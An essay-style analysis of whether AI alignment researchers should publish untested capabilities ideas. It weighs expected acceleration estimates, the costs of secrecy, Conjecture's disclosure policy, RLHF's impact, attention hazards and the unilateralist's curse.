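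This is what one would expect if a good idea is hard to replace with experiments. The two older models were free to try anything but found nothing close to the human method. But Sol did much better than Fable 5 although neither knew of the method, so other factors matter too. The newer models were also generally more capable and might have beaten the older ones even without knowing about the method. A fair comparison would test the same model with and without that knowledge. Even the newer models' partial success doesn't isolate the value of an idea, because a model that knows of a published method also knows that it worked for somebody.

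The study used only a few models and one target method, so the percentages could be quite different on another problem. *NanoGPT-Bench* (2026) also reports a low score, with agents recovering 9.3% of human progress. The score doesn't show why. An agent can fall short because it never thinks of the right change, thinks of it but tries something else, or writes faulty code. A high score would also be hard to interpret if the human solutions were public, since an agent might have remembered a change it appeared to discover.

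The nanoGPT speedrun experiment allows a cleaner comparison, because the same models attempted the same problems with and without hints. A prose description made a modest difference at best, while pseudocode helped the best model much more. Every hint was correct, so an idea not marked as correct could have helped at most this much.

A more direct test of Gao's claim would have agents attempt the same task with no ideas, with an unmarked list of 50 ideas that includes the right one, or with the right idea marked as correct. If the unmarked list helped almost as much as the marked idea, the agents had mainly needed the idea itself. If the list hardly helped, they had mainly needed to know which idea to pursue.

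The agents in Kirgis's study started with reasonable hypotheses and went wrong later, which suggests that a lack of plausible ideas wasn't their main problem. But plausible ideas from AI models may be less varied than they appear. Sutskever told Patel that models from different companies resemble one another because the companies train them on much the same data. He doubted that even copies of himself would add much, since a team benefits from people who think differently. If he is right, a thousand agents may produce only a few distinct ideas.

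### When each side is right

A laboratory finds a good idea only if the idea gets onto its list and somebody there recognises it. If L is the chance of the first and R the chance of the second, given the first, then

chance of success = L × R

Suppose L is 90% and R is 20%, so the laboratory succeeds 18% of the time. If a stranger makes sure the idea is on the list, without showing that it is correct, the success rate rises to 20%. Perfect judgement would instead raise it to 90%. Now suppose L is 10% and R is 60%, so the laboratory succeeds 6% of the time. Perfect judgement would raise this only to 10%, while making sure the idea is on the list would raise it to 60%.

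Most proposals for improving current models are probably in the first situation. Many people work on the same visible problems, have read the same papers, and can think of far more changes than they can test. If one of them misses an idea, someone else will often think of it within months. Gao's claim fits this kind of research well.

The opposing case is strongest where researchers haven't recognised the problem, as with Shannon, or where they all search in the same place. The idea must still come with enough evidence for a reader to take it seriously, such as a proof or an argument that the right specialist can check. Without either, L rises but R stays close to zero, and the idea stays on the list with the others.

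Researchers usually can't see that they are missing an important idea, so it is hard to know in advance which situation a field is in. If Byrnes is right that somebody has probably already proposed the next paradigm, even the next great idea in AI is probably already public, but someone still has to show that it works, or one of the few readers who could recognize that it is correct has to find it.

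## What it costs to share an untested idea, and to withhold it

An author with an untested idea about AI usually can't tell whether it is one of the few good ones, but still has to decide whether to post it. Leake worries that a post brings dangerous AI closer. The average size of that effect depends on four things, and the author can at least guess at each one separately.

### The expected acceleration

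expected acceleration = chance the idea works × chance it is not already known × chance that someone able acts on it because of the post × time saved if it works

Each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so the second is the chance that a working idea is new to the people who could use it. Working ideas are less likely to be new than ideas in general, because people publish successes more often than failures. The third chance excludes readers who would have tried the idea anyway. Time saved means how much sooner the whole field reaches a given level of capability, so a trick that saves one laboratory a month may save the field only a day.

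The numbers in this table are made up and only illustrate how the parts combine.

| Post | Works | Not known | Someone acts | Time saved | Expected acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown author's bare idea | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 14 days | 2 minutes |
| Credible author's tested result | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 14 days | 2.5 days |
| Long-shot idea for a new paradigm | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 730 days | 5 minutes |
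| Unknown author's bare idea when testing is cheap | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 14 days | 1 hour |

The unknown author's idea has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing AI forward by two weeks, so posting it would bring AI forward by about two minutes on average.

The credible author's result causes about 1,750 times as much acceleration, although it would save no more time if it worked. It is 14 times as likely to work and 2.5 times as likely to be new, but the biggest difference is that a capable person is 50 times as likely to act on it.

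The long shot's average loss is close to the bare idea's because its tiny chance of working roughly offsets the two years it would save. That average of about five minutes reflects a 1 in 200,000 chance of losing two years. Someone who thinks losing two years of preparation would be far more than 52 times as bad as losing two weeks has reason to worry about the long shot more than the average suggests.

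If testing is cheap, sharing the untested idea does 30 times as much harm. The estimate of an hour is probably too high, though, because it assumes the field would adopt the idea after a cheap test, and many ideas would still need an expensive run at scale.

Some of these inputs are much better known than others. Tests of published ideas put the hit rate between a twentieth and a third, and an author can partly check whether an idea is new by searching the literature. But nobody has measured how often able readers act on a stranger's post. If the chance that one does were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the bare idea would speed things up by about a second, and if it were 0.1, by 20 minutes. The number of able readers also depends on what the next advances cost. One LessWrong commenter asked whether adding the abilities that language models still lack will take ten times as much money at each step,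 or whether a university group could do it with under $5,000 of computing.

The time saved is just as uncertain, but the table's figure of 14 days looks generous. A commenter on Christiano's (2023) *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* guessed that advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. By that estimate, an ordinary idea that saved 14 days would matter about as much as the release of ChatGPT. If the idea would save the field only half a day, the unknown author's post does about four seconds of harm.

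### The same harm in hours of research

Suppose that 1,000 alignment researchers each work 2,000 hours a year, and that the harm from faster progress is the research they no longer have time to do. If the deadline comes two minutes sooner, they lose about 8 working hours between them. They lose 20 hours to the long shot, 230 to the bare idea with cheap testing, and about 13,400 to the credible author's tested result, which is nearly seven years of one person's work.

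An author can compare these figures with the time a post might save. If a comment has a 1 in 5 chance of sparing the author a wasted 40-hour week, posting the bare idea saves 8 hours on average, which is just enough to justify it. Posting the tested result would be justified only if it saved alignment researchers almost seven years of work, and few posts save that much. This supports Chan's exception for tested training tricks.

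If ideas became much easier to test, the decision about whether to post the same untested idea could reverse, because the post would then have to save nearly six weeks of work to be worthwhile. Easier testing also helps alignment researchers use one another's ideas, so the benefit of posting would grow too, though perhaps not thirtyfold.

The comparison covers only research time. Governments would also have less time to prepare for dangerous AI, while people who benefit from useful AI would get it sooner.

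### What secrecy does to judgement

Beren Millidge, who had worked at the alignment company Conjecture, once favoured keeping potentially dangerous ideas secret but turned against the practice after seeing how it worked. Millidge still thinks that someone who discovers how to train models 100 times faster should generally not share the discovery, but objects to treating ordinary, untested ideas the same way.

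A researcher who withholds an idea misses criticism from outsiders, who might see at once why it can't work. Experiments could also reveal mistakes, but alignment researchers often lack the time or skill to run them, and colleagues may disapprove of anyone who tests a capabilities idea. Without criticism or experiments, the researcher doesn't find out whether the idea is good, and gets no better at telling good ideas from bad. Millidge reports hearing many times about "super infohazardous" ideas that, once revealed, turned out to have been in the literature for years.

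Secrecy also encourages people to exaggerate. Someone who claims to have a dangerous idea seems both clever and responsible, and nobody can check the claim. Millidge compares this to a market in which traders can't bet against an overpriced stock. Inside an organisation, access to secrets becomes a sign of status. Leaders can defend a decision by saying the reasons are too dangerous to share, and a dishonest leader can use the same excuse to stop employees from telling each other what they know or to threaten a whistleblower.

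When researchers withhold ideas, the field loses newcomers, and this loss probably grows more over time than any other. Millidge argues that if only the experts of 2012 had been allowed to know about AlexNet, most of the people who have since advanced machine learning would never have entered the field. Members of a trusted circle can give one another feedback, but the circle can't include people nobody has heard of yet. A commenter on Leake's post asked how new researchers could establish themselves if they never published anything.

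Millidge's evidence is personal experience, without counts or a comparison with more open organisations. Millidge would also never have heard a dangerous idea that its author successfully kept secret, so the secret ideas Millidge did hear may have been worse than average. People exaggerate their public ideas too, but others can test those.

### A small field has more to lose

A commenter on Leake's post, apparently the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety. The commenter argued that if safety researchers are equally good and all of them switched to capabilities full time, they would speed capabilities up by less than 10%. But if they stopped publishing and this halved their productivity, safety research would slow down by 50%.

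The argument doesn't depend on the assumed figure of one half. If the aim is for alignment to keep pace with capabilities, withholding ideas helps only if it slows capabilities by a larger percentage than it slows alignment. Safety researchers help capabilities mostly by accident. If a twentieth of their work also advances capabilities, they add less than 0.5% to the speed of capabilities, so withholding ideas would be counterproductive even if it slowed alignment by only 1%.

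Someone replied that safety research can advance capabilities far more than its size would suggest. Their example was RLHF, which they said helped OpenAI turn a strange text predictor into a popular product. Greenblatt was sceptical of the example but agreed that the calculation would fail if safety researchers produced more valuable capabilities advances than people who were trying to produce them.

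People disagree about how much RLHF contributed. Christiano argued that it wasn't very important to companies' income at the time and that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. One critic in the comments estimated that ChatGPT brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI and gave RLHF most of the credit. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently went without RLHF for a few months and behaved so badly that the critic thought it commercially unviable. Others answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free and easy to use, or because the underlying model had improved.

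A defender of Christiano's view calculated that $10 billion was 2–5% of a year's investment in AI, broadly defined, and might have brought advanced AI forward by a week or two. The critic accepted the percentage but thought this money went more directly into building general AI and sped it up perhaps three to five times as much, or by 3 to 10 weeks. Both estimates are informed guesses and don't settle the question.

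It also matters how soon somebody else would have done the work. Elsewhere in the discussion of *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, a participant thought somebody else would probably have tried RLHF, and that the OpenAI researcher John Schulman would have done it or something equally good. One commenter concluded that the safety work on RLHF would then have made no difference to capabilities. The reply was that most science mainly makes things happen sooner, so the speedup still counts.

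RLHF shows that a result from alignment research can have a large effect on capabilities. But Christiano had worked on it for years at a leading laboratory and had tested it in experiments, so it belongs with the credible author's tested result in the table. It is weak evidence about what happens when somebody posts an untested idea on a forum.

Greenblatt's calculation also assumes that alignment research achieves something. Chan suspected that this was the largest disagreement with Leake. If so-called alignment work does nothing for alignment, even a tiny contribution to capabilities is a reason to stop it. Chan said that researchers should stop in that case, but wanted Leake to argue for it openly.

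Chan also thought that very few capabilities insights, if any, had come out of alignment work, and asked for examples. If the examples were too dangerous to publish, a trusted third party could check them and report only whether they existed. The report would be useful evidence, but a list of past cases could easily miss a rare and very harmful one.

### Whether the direction is enough

Leake thinks an author should ask only whether a post pushes in the right direction, because the risk of disaster depends on many small effects and a small push in the wrong direction is still wrong. This is correct if "direction" means whether the post does more good than harm overall. An author whose post does slightly more harm than good can't excuse it on the grounds that the net harm is small. If ten thousand authors used that excuse for ideas like the unknown author's, together they would make dangerous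 AI arrive about two weeks sooner.

But the author can't know whether the total effect is positive without knowing how large each effect is. Suppose a post sets alignment back 8 hours by speeding up capabilities and saves it 20 hours through useful comments, so the total is positive. If able readers are three times as likely to act on the post as the author assumed, the loss roughly triples, to 23 hours, and the total is negative. Authors don't know that probability to within a factor of three, or even a hundred. Leake avoids the problem by claiming that posts almost never help alignment more than capabilities, but this is itself a claim about how large the effects are.

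How much care is worth taking before sharing also depends on how much research time sharing would use. Asking two colleagues to spend half a day each on a bare idea would use about as much time as posting it would. For a tested result, weeks of discussion could easily be worthwhile.

Another commenter objected that if no help to capabilities is acceptable, nobody may say anything about AI in a group. The objection is a little unfair to Leake, who asks authors to compare how much a post helps each side, but it does apply to anyone who counts every possible contribution to capabilities and ignores what is lost by staying silent.

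### Rules for deciding

Few people will estimate four uncertain numbers before every post, so several have proposed simpler rules. Millidge would call an idea infohazardous only if there is strong evidence that

1. it advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS;
2. it works on real systems at scale;
3. machine learning researchers don't already know it reasonably well; and
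4. it is purely about capabilities, with no reason to expect it to affect safety differently.

The first three conditions correspond to the time saved, the chance that the idea works and the chance that it isn't already known. The rule leaves out who is speaking or listening.

No untested idea can meet the second condition, so people would be free to share all of them. That freedom suits an unknown author on a forum, but it is much less suitable for someone about to suggest a promising idea to a laboratory that could test it next week. Only someone who has already run the experiments could prove that an idea is dangerous, and a cautious author may refuse to run them.

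Steven Byrnes thought the rule might have been an improvement where Millidge worked but objected to it as a general standard. Besides the question of speaker and audience, he rejected the requirement that an idea work at scale, since it would exempt early parts of a new paradigm, such as the fuel in his rocket analogy. He also thought the fourth condition was the wrong way to weigh harms against benefits, because an idea can help alignment a little and still be better kept quiet.

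Byrnes suggests asking whether, if the idea is true, capabilities researchers will discover and publish it anyway before AI becomes transformative. If they will, its author can work on something else and return to the idea once it is public, having lost little if it is wrong. This is probably the best simple rule for somebody with plenty of other useful work. But leading laboratories may use an idea without ever publishing it, so the author could wait for years without learning whether the idea was wrong or merely secret.

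Many people draw the opposite conclusion from the prediction that somebody else will publish soon, and say that publishing now does no harm. One writer was planning an essay on why AI will need to be more agentic to carry out ambitious tasks, but worried that a convincing explanation would encourage developers to build such systems. The writer guessed that somebody else would have tried any resulting experiment within a couple of months anyway, and leaned towards explaining the argument plainly.

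Predicting that a rival will soon publish the same idea isn't enough to decide whether to publish first, because it weakens both the case for publishing and the case for waiting. If the rival will publish in a month, publishing today speeds up progress by at most a month, and waiting delays the benefits by at most a month.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think researchers should ignore the argument that others will publish anyway and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose ten groups have the same idea, and each publishes at once because it expects the other nine to. Their predictions may all be accurate, but the idea comes out as early as possible. If all ten hold back, it may stay private for much longer. This reasoning works when other groups are likely to follow the same rule. An author whom nobody will copy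 still has to consider what the others will actually do.

Collections of advice on sharing ideas tend to put the size of an idea's possible effect before its novelty. Under a rule summarised by Nonlinear, a charity incubator, an author first considers how large an effect the information could have. If the effect is small, the author can share the information. If it is large, the author considers restricting the information only if few other people know it or soon will. Nonlinear also points out that an author can publish a secret later but can't take back a publication, which is a reason to wait when the answer is unclear.

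### Showing an idea to a few people first

Authors can also choose a middle option, such as showing an idea to a colleague before posting it. Suppose 1 in 100 of an author's ideas would set alignment research back 10,000 hours if posted, and each of the others would save 40 hours. Posting them all would lose about 60 hours per idea on average. If a colleague first spent an hour reviewing each idea, and stopped 80% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the rest, posting only the approved ideas would gain about 17 hours per idea, including the review time. That is also better than posting nothing.

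The colleague has to catch at least 63% of the dangerous ideas for this to be worthwhile. That may be unrealistic if the colleague must predict which methods work, since experts have done poorly at that. But it is easier to notice that an idea comes with good experimental results, that a reader could try it in an afternoon, or that somebody published it in 2021.

Chan recommends that researchers form high-trust groups, such as a research organisation, share work inside them, and think about side effects before publishing more widely. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had similarly suggested that the whole field explore risk assessment before publication in areas of special concern, and share some AI research on cyberattacks only between trusted organisations.

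Conjecture turned this approach into a written policy, with three levels:

- Only people on a written list may know about a secret project.
- Members of named groups, such as the staff of another alignment organisation, may know about a private one.
- Anyone may know about a public project.

A coordinator has access to everything and helps decide each project's level of secrecy. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret. Making a private project public requires the agreement of all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. An employee who deliberately breaks the policy loses their job.

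Conjecture gives a reason for keeping the lists short. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping the company's secrets, there is only a 21% chance that all of them will. Even at 99% each, the chance is 74%. If only three people know the secrets, at 95% each, it is 86%. The calculation assumes that people leak independently, and a leak does harm only if it reaches somebody who can use it. Still, the calculation shows why a secret is hard to keep when a whole company knows it.

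The policy also describes drawbacks of secrecy: 99% of ideas are "brain food", valuable only because people share them, and working on secret projects can be emotionally hard. These drawbacks fit badly with the policy's default of keeping almost anything related to capabilities secret. The default makes more sense for a company that trains models and might produce a tested result than for somebody with only an untested idea.

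Commenters on Leake's post tried to design something similar for a forum. One proposed restricting sensitive posts to members endorsed by another member, logging who opened them, and suspending anyone who opened suspiciously many. Another pointed out that readers could share screenshots. The proposal might still stop one spy from collecting everything, but it wouldn't stop a reader from remembering a short idea and repeating it.

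For similar reasons, staged publication works better for systems than for ideas. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use them to produce fake news and reviews. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version, partly to show that holding the model back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe also list what researchers can release separately: basic insights, detailed results, code, data, trained models and easy-to-use tools. A researcher with a high-level idea has only the basic insight to release or withhold.

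Different parts of a publication also help different readers. Shevlane and Dafoe say the readers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to have discovered it themselves. Code is most useful to less capable readers, since experts can often rebuild it from the paper. An idea without code mainly helps capable readers who had missed it. Withholding code therefore does little to stop a leading laboratory from using a good idea, and it will do less to stop others as coding agents improve.

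### Drawing attention to an idea

Bostrom notes that an idea hazard can arise when a developer is already prepared enough to work out the details. A leading AI laboratory fits that description well, but it usually lacks a reason to choose a particular idea over hundreds of others.

Bostrom's separate category of attention hazard covers that choice. An adversary must search through countless possible ways to do harm, and anyone who points to the most effective ones makes the search easier, even if all of them are public. In the formula, "not already known" should therefore mean that capable readers wouldn't otherwise have considered the idea in time.

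Drawing attention to an idea is hazardous only if the person doing so is credible. Bostrom's adversary learns something from seeing what the other side's experts fear, but a laboratory learns very little from a stranger's list of interesting papers. Conjecture, whose staff build and test models, treats it as a hazard to let outsiders know that it is using a published technique to train networks faster, or even that it is interested in doing so. That precaution is sensible if outsiders respect Conjecture's judgement, but it would be odd for someone whose work nobody follows.

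Hiding an idea can send the same signal. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices someone hiding something may conclude that it is valuable. Conjecture advises employees to talk about other work and not to volunteer that they have secrets, though it wants them to be honest if asked directly. Publicly announcing a brilliant idea that is too dangerous to describe seems a particularly poor compromise, because the author gets no feedback and readers learn that there may be something to look for.

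### When several people have the same idea

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms might produce a chain reaction and a very powerful explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. Other scientists were doing similar experiments and may have made the same decision. When war broke out, Rotblat feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project.

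*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives this as a possible example of a general problem. When any one of several people can act for all of them, the person with the most optimistic estimate of the action's value decides. The action then happens too often, even if everyone is well-intentioned and unbiased.

Suppose the true value of publishing an idea is −1, and each person who has the idea estimates its value with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would do good. The chance that at least one of N people thinks so is

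1 − 0.84^N

which is about 50% for four people and 97% for twenty. If one of the twenty resolves never to publish, the chance falls only to 96%. A cautious person therefore achieves little alone when many others have the same idea, and much more if their caution is part of a rule that the others follow.

Requiring everybody to agree creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person then decides. Conjecture's rule does this by requiring all members to approve before a private project becomes public. If publication is worth +1 and five members judge it independently with the same errors as before, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly block it. A majority vote would block it 3% of the time. If publication is worth −1, a majority vote would wrongly approve it 3% of the time, compared with 58% if any of the five could publish alone.

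People who have had the same idea often don't know about one another, and they can't hold a vote without revealing the idea. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person can still allow for the problem by imagining that all the others have decided against publishing, then asking whether publishing still seems right. In their example, actions are as likely to be good as bad, and errors in estimating their value are as large as the real differences in value. A person deciding alone should then act whenever the estimated value is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and to 1 with four.

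*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people are wrong to think the unilateralist's curse affects all agents, including rational ones. People who know about the curse can correct for it, but they can also overcorrect if each assumes that many other people have the idea when only one does.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the word "curse" and notes that people often bring up the idea to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues accept that much historical progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have outvoted. But they reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse may have helped to offset the strong deference of earlier societies.

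Modern researchers win jobs and prizes for being first, so there is less reason to expect them to publish too little. Alignment researchers who follow Leake's advice may be an exception. For most bare ideas, the field loses a few hours if an author misjudges the danger, whether the author shares the idea or withholds it, so the curse hardly matters. It matters for something like a tested training trick that several groups have found independently, because the least worried group will decide when everyone else gets it.
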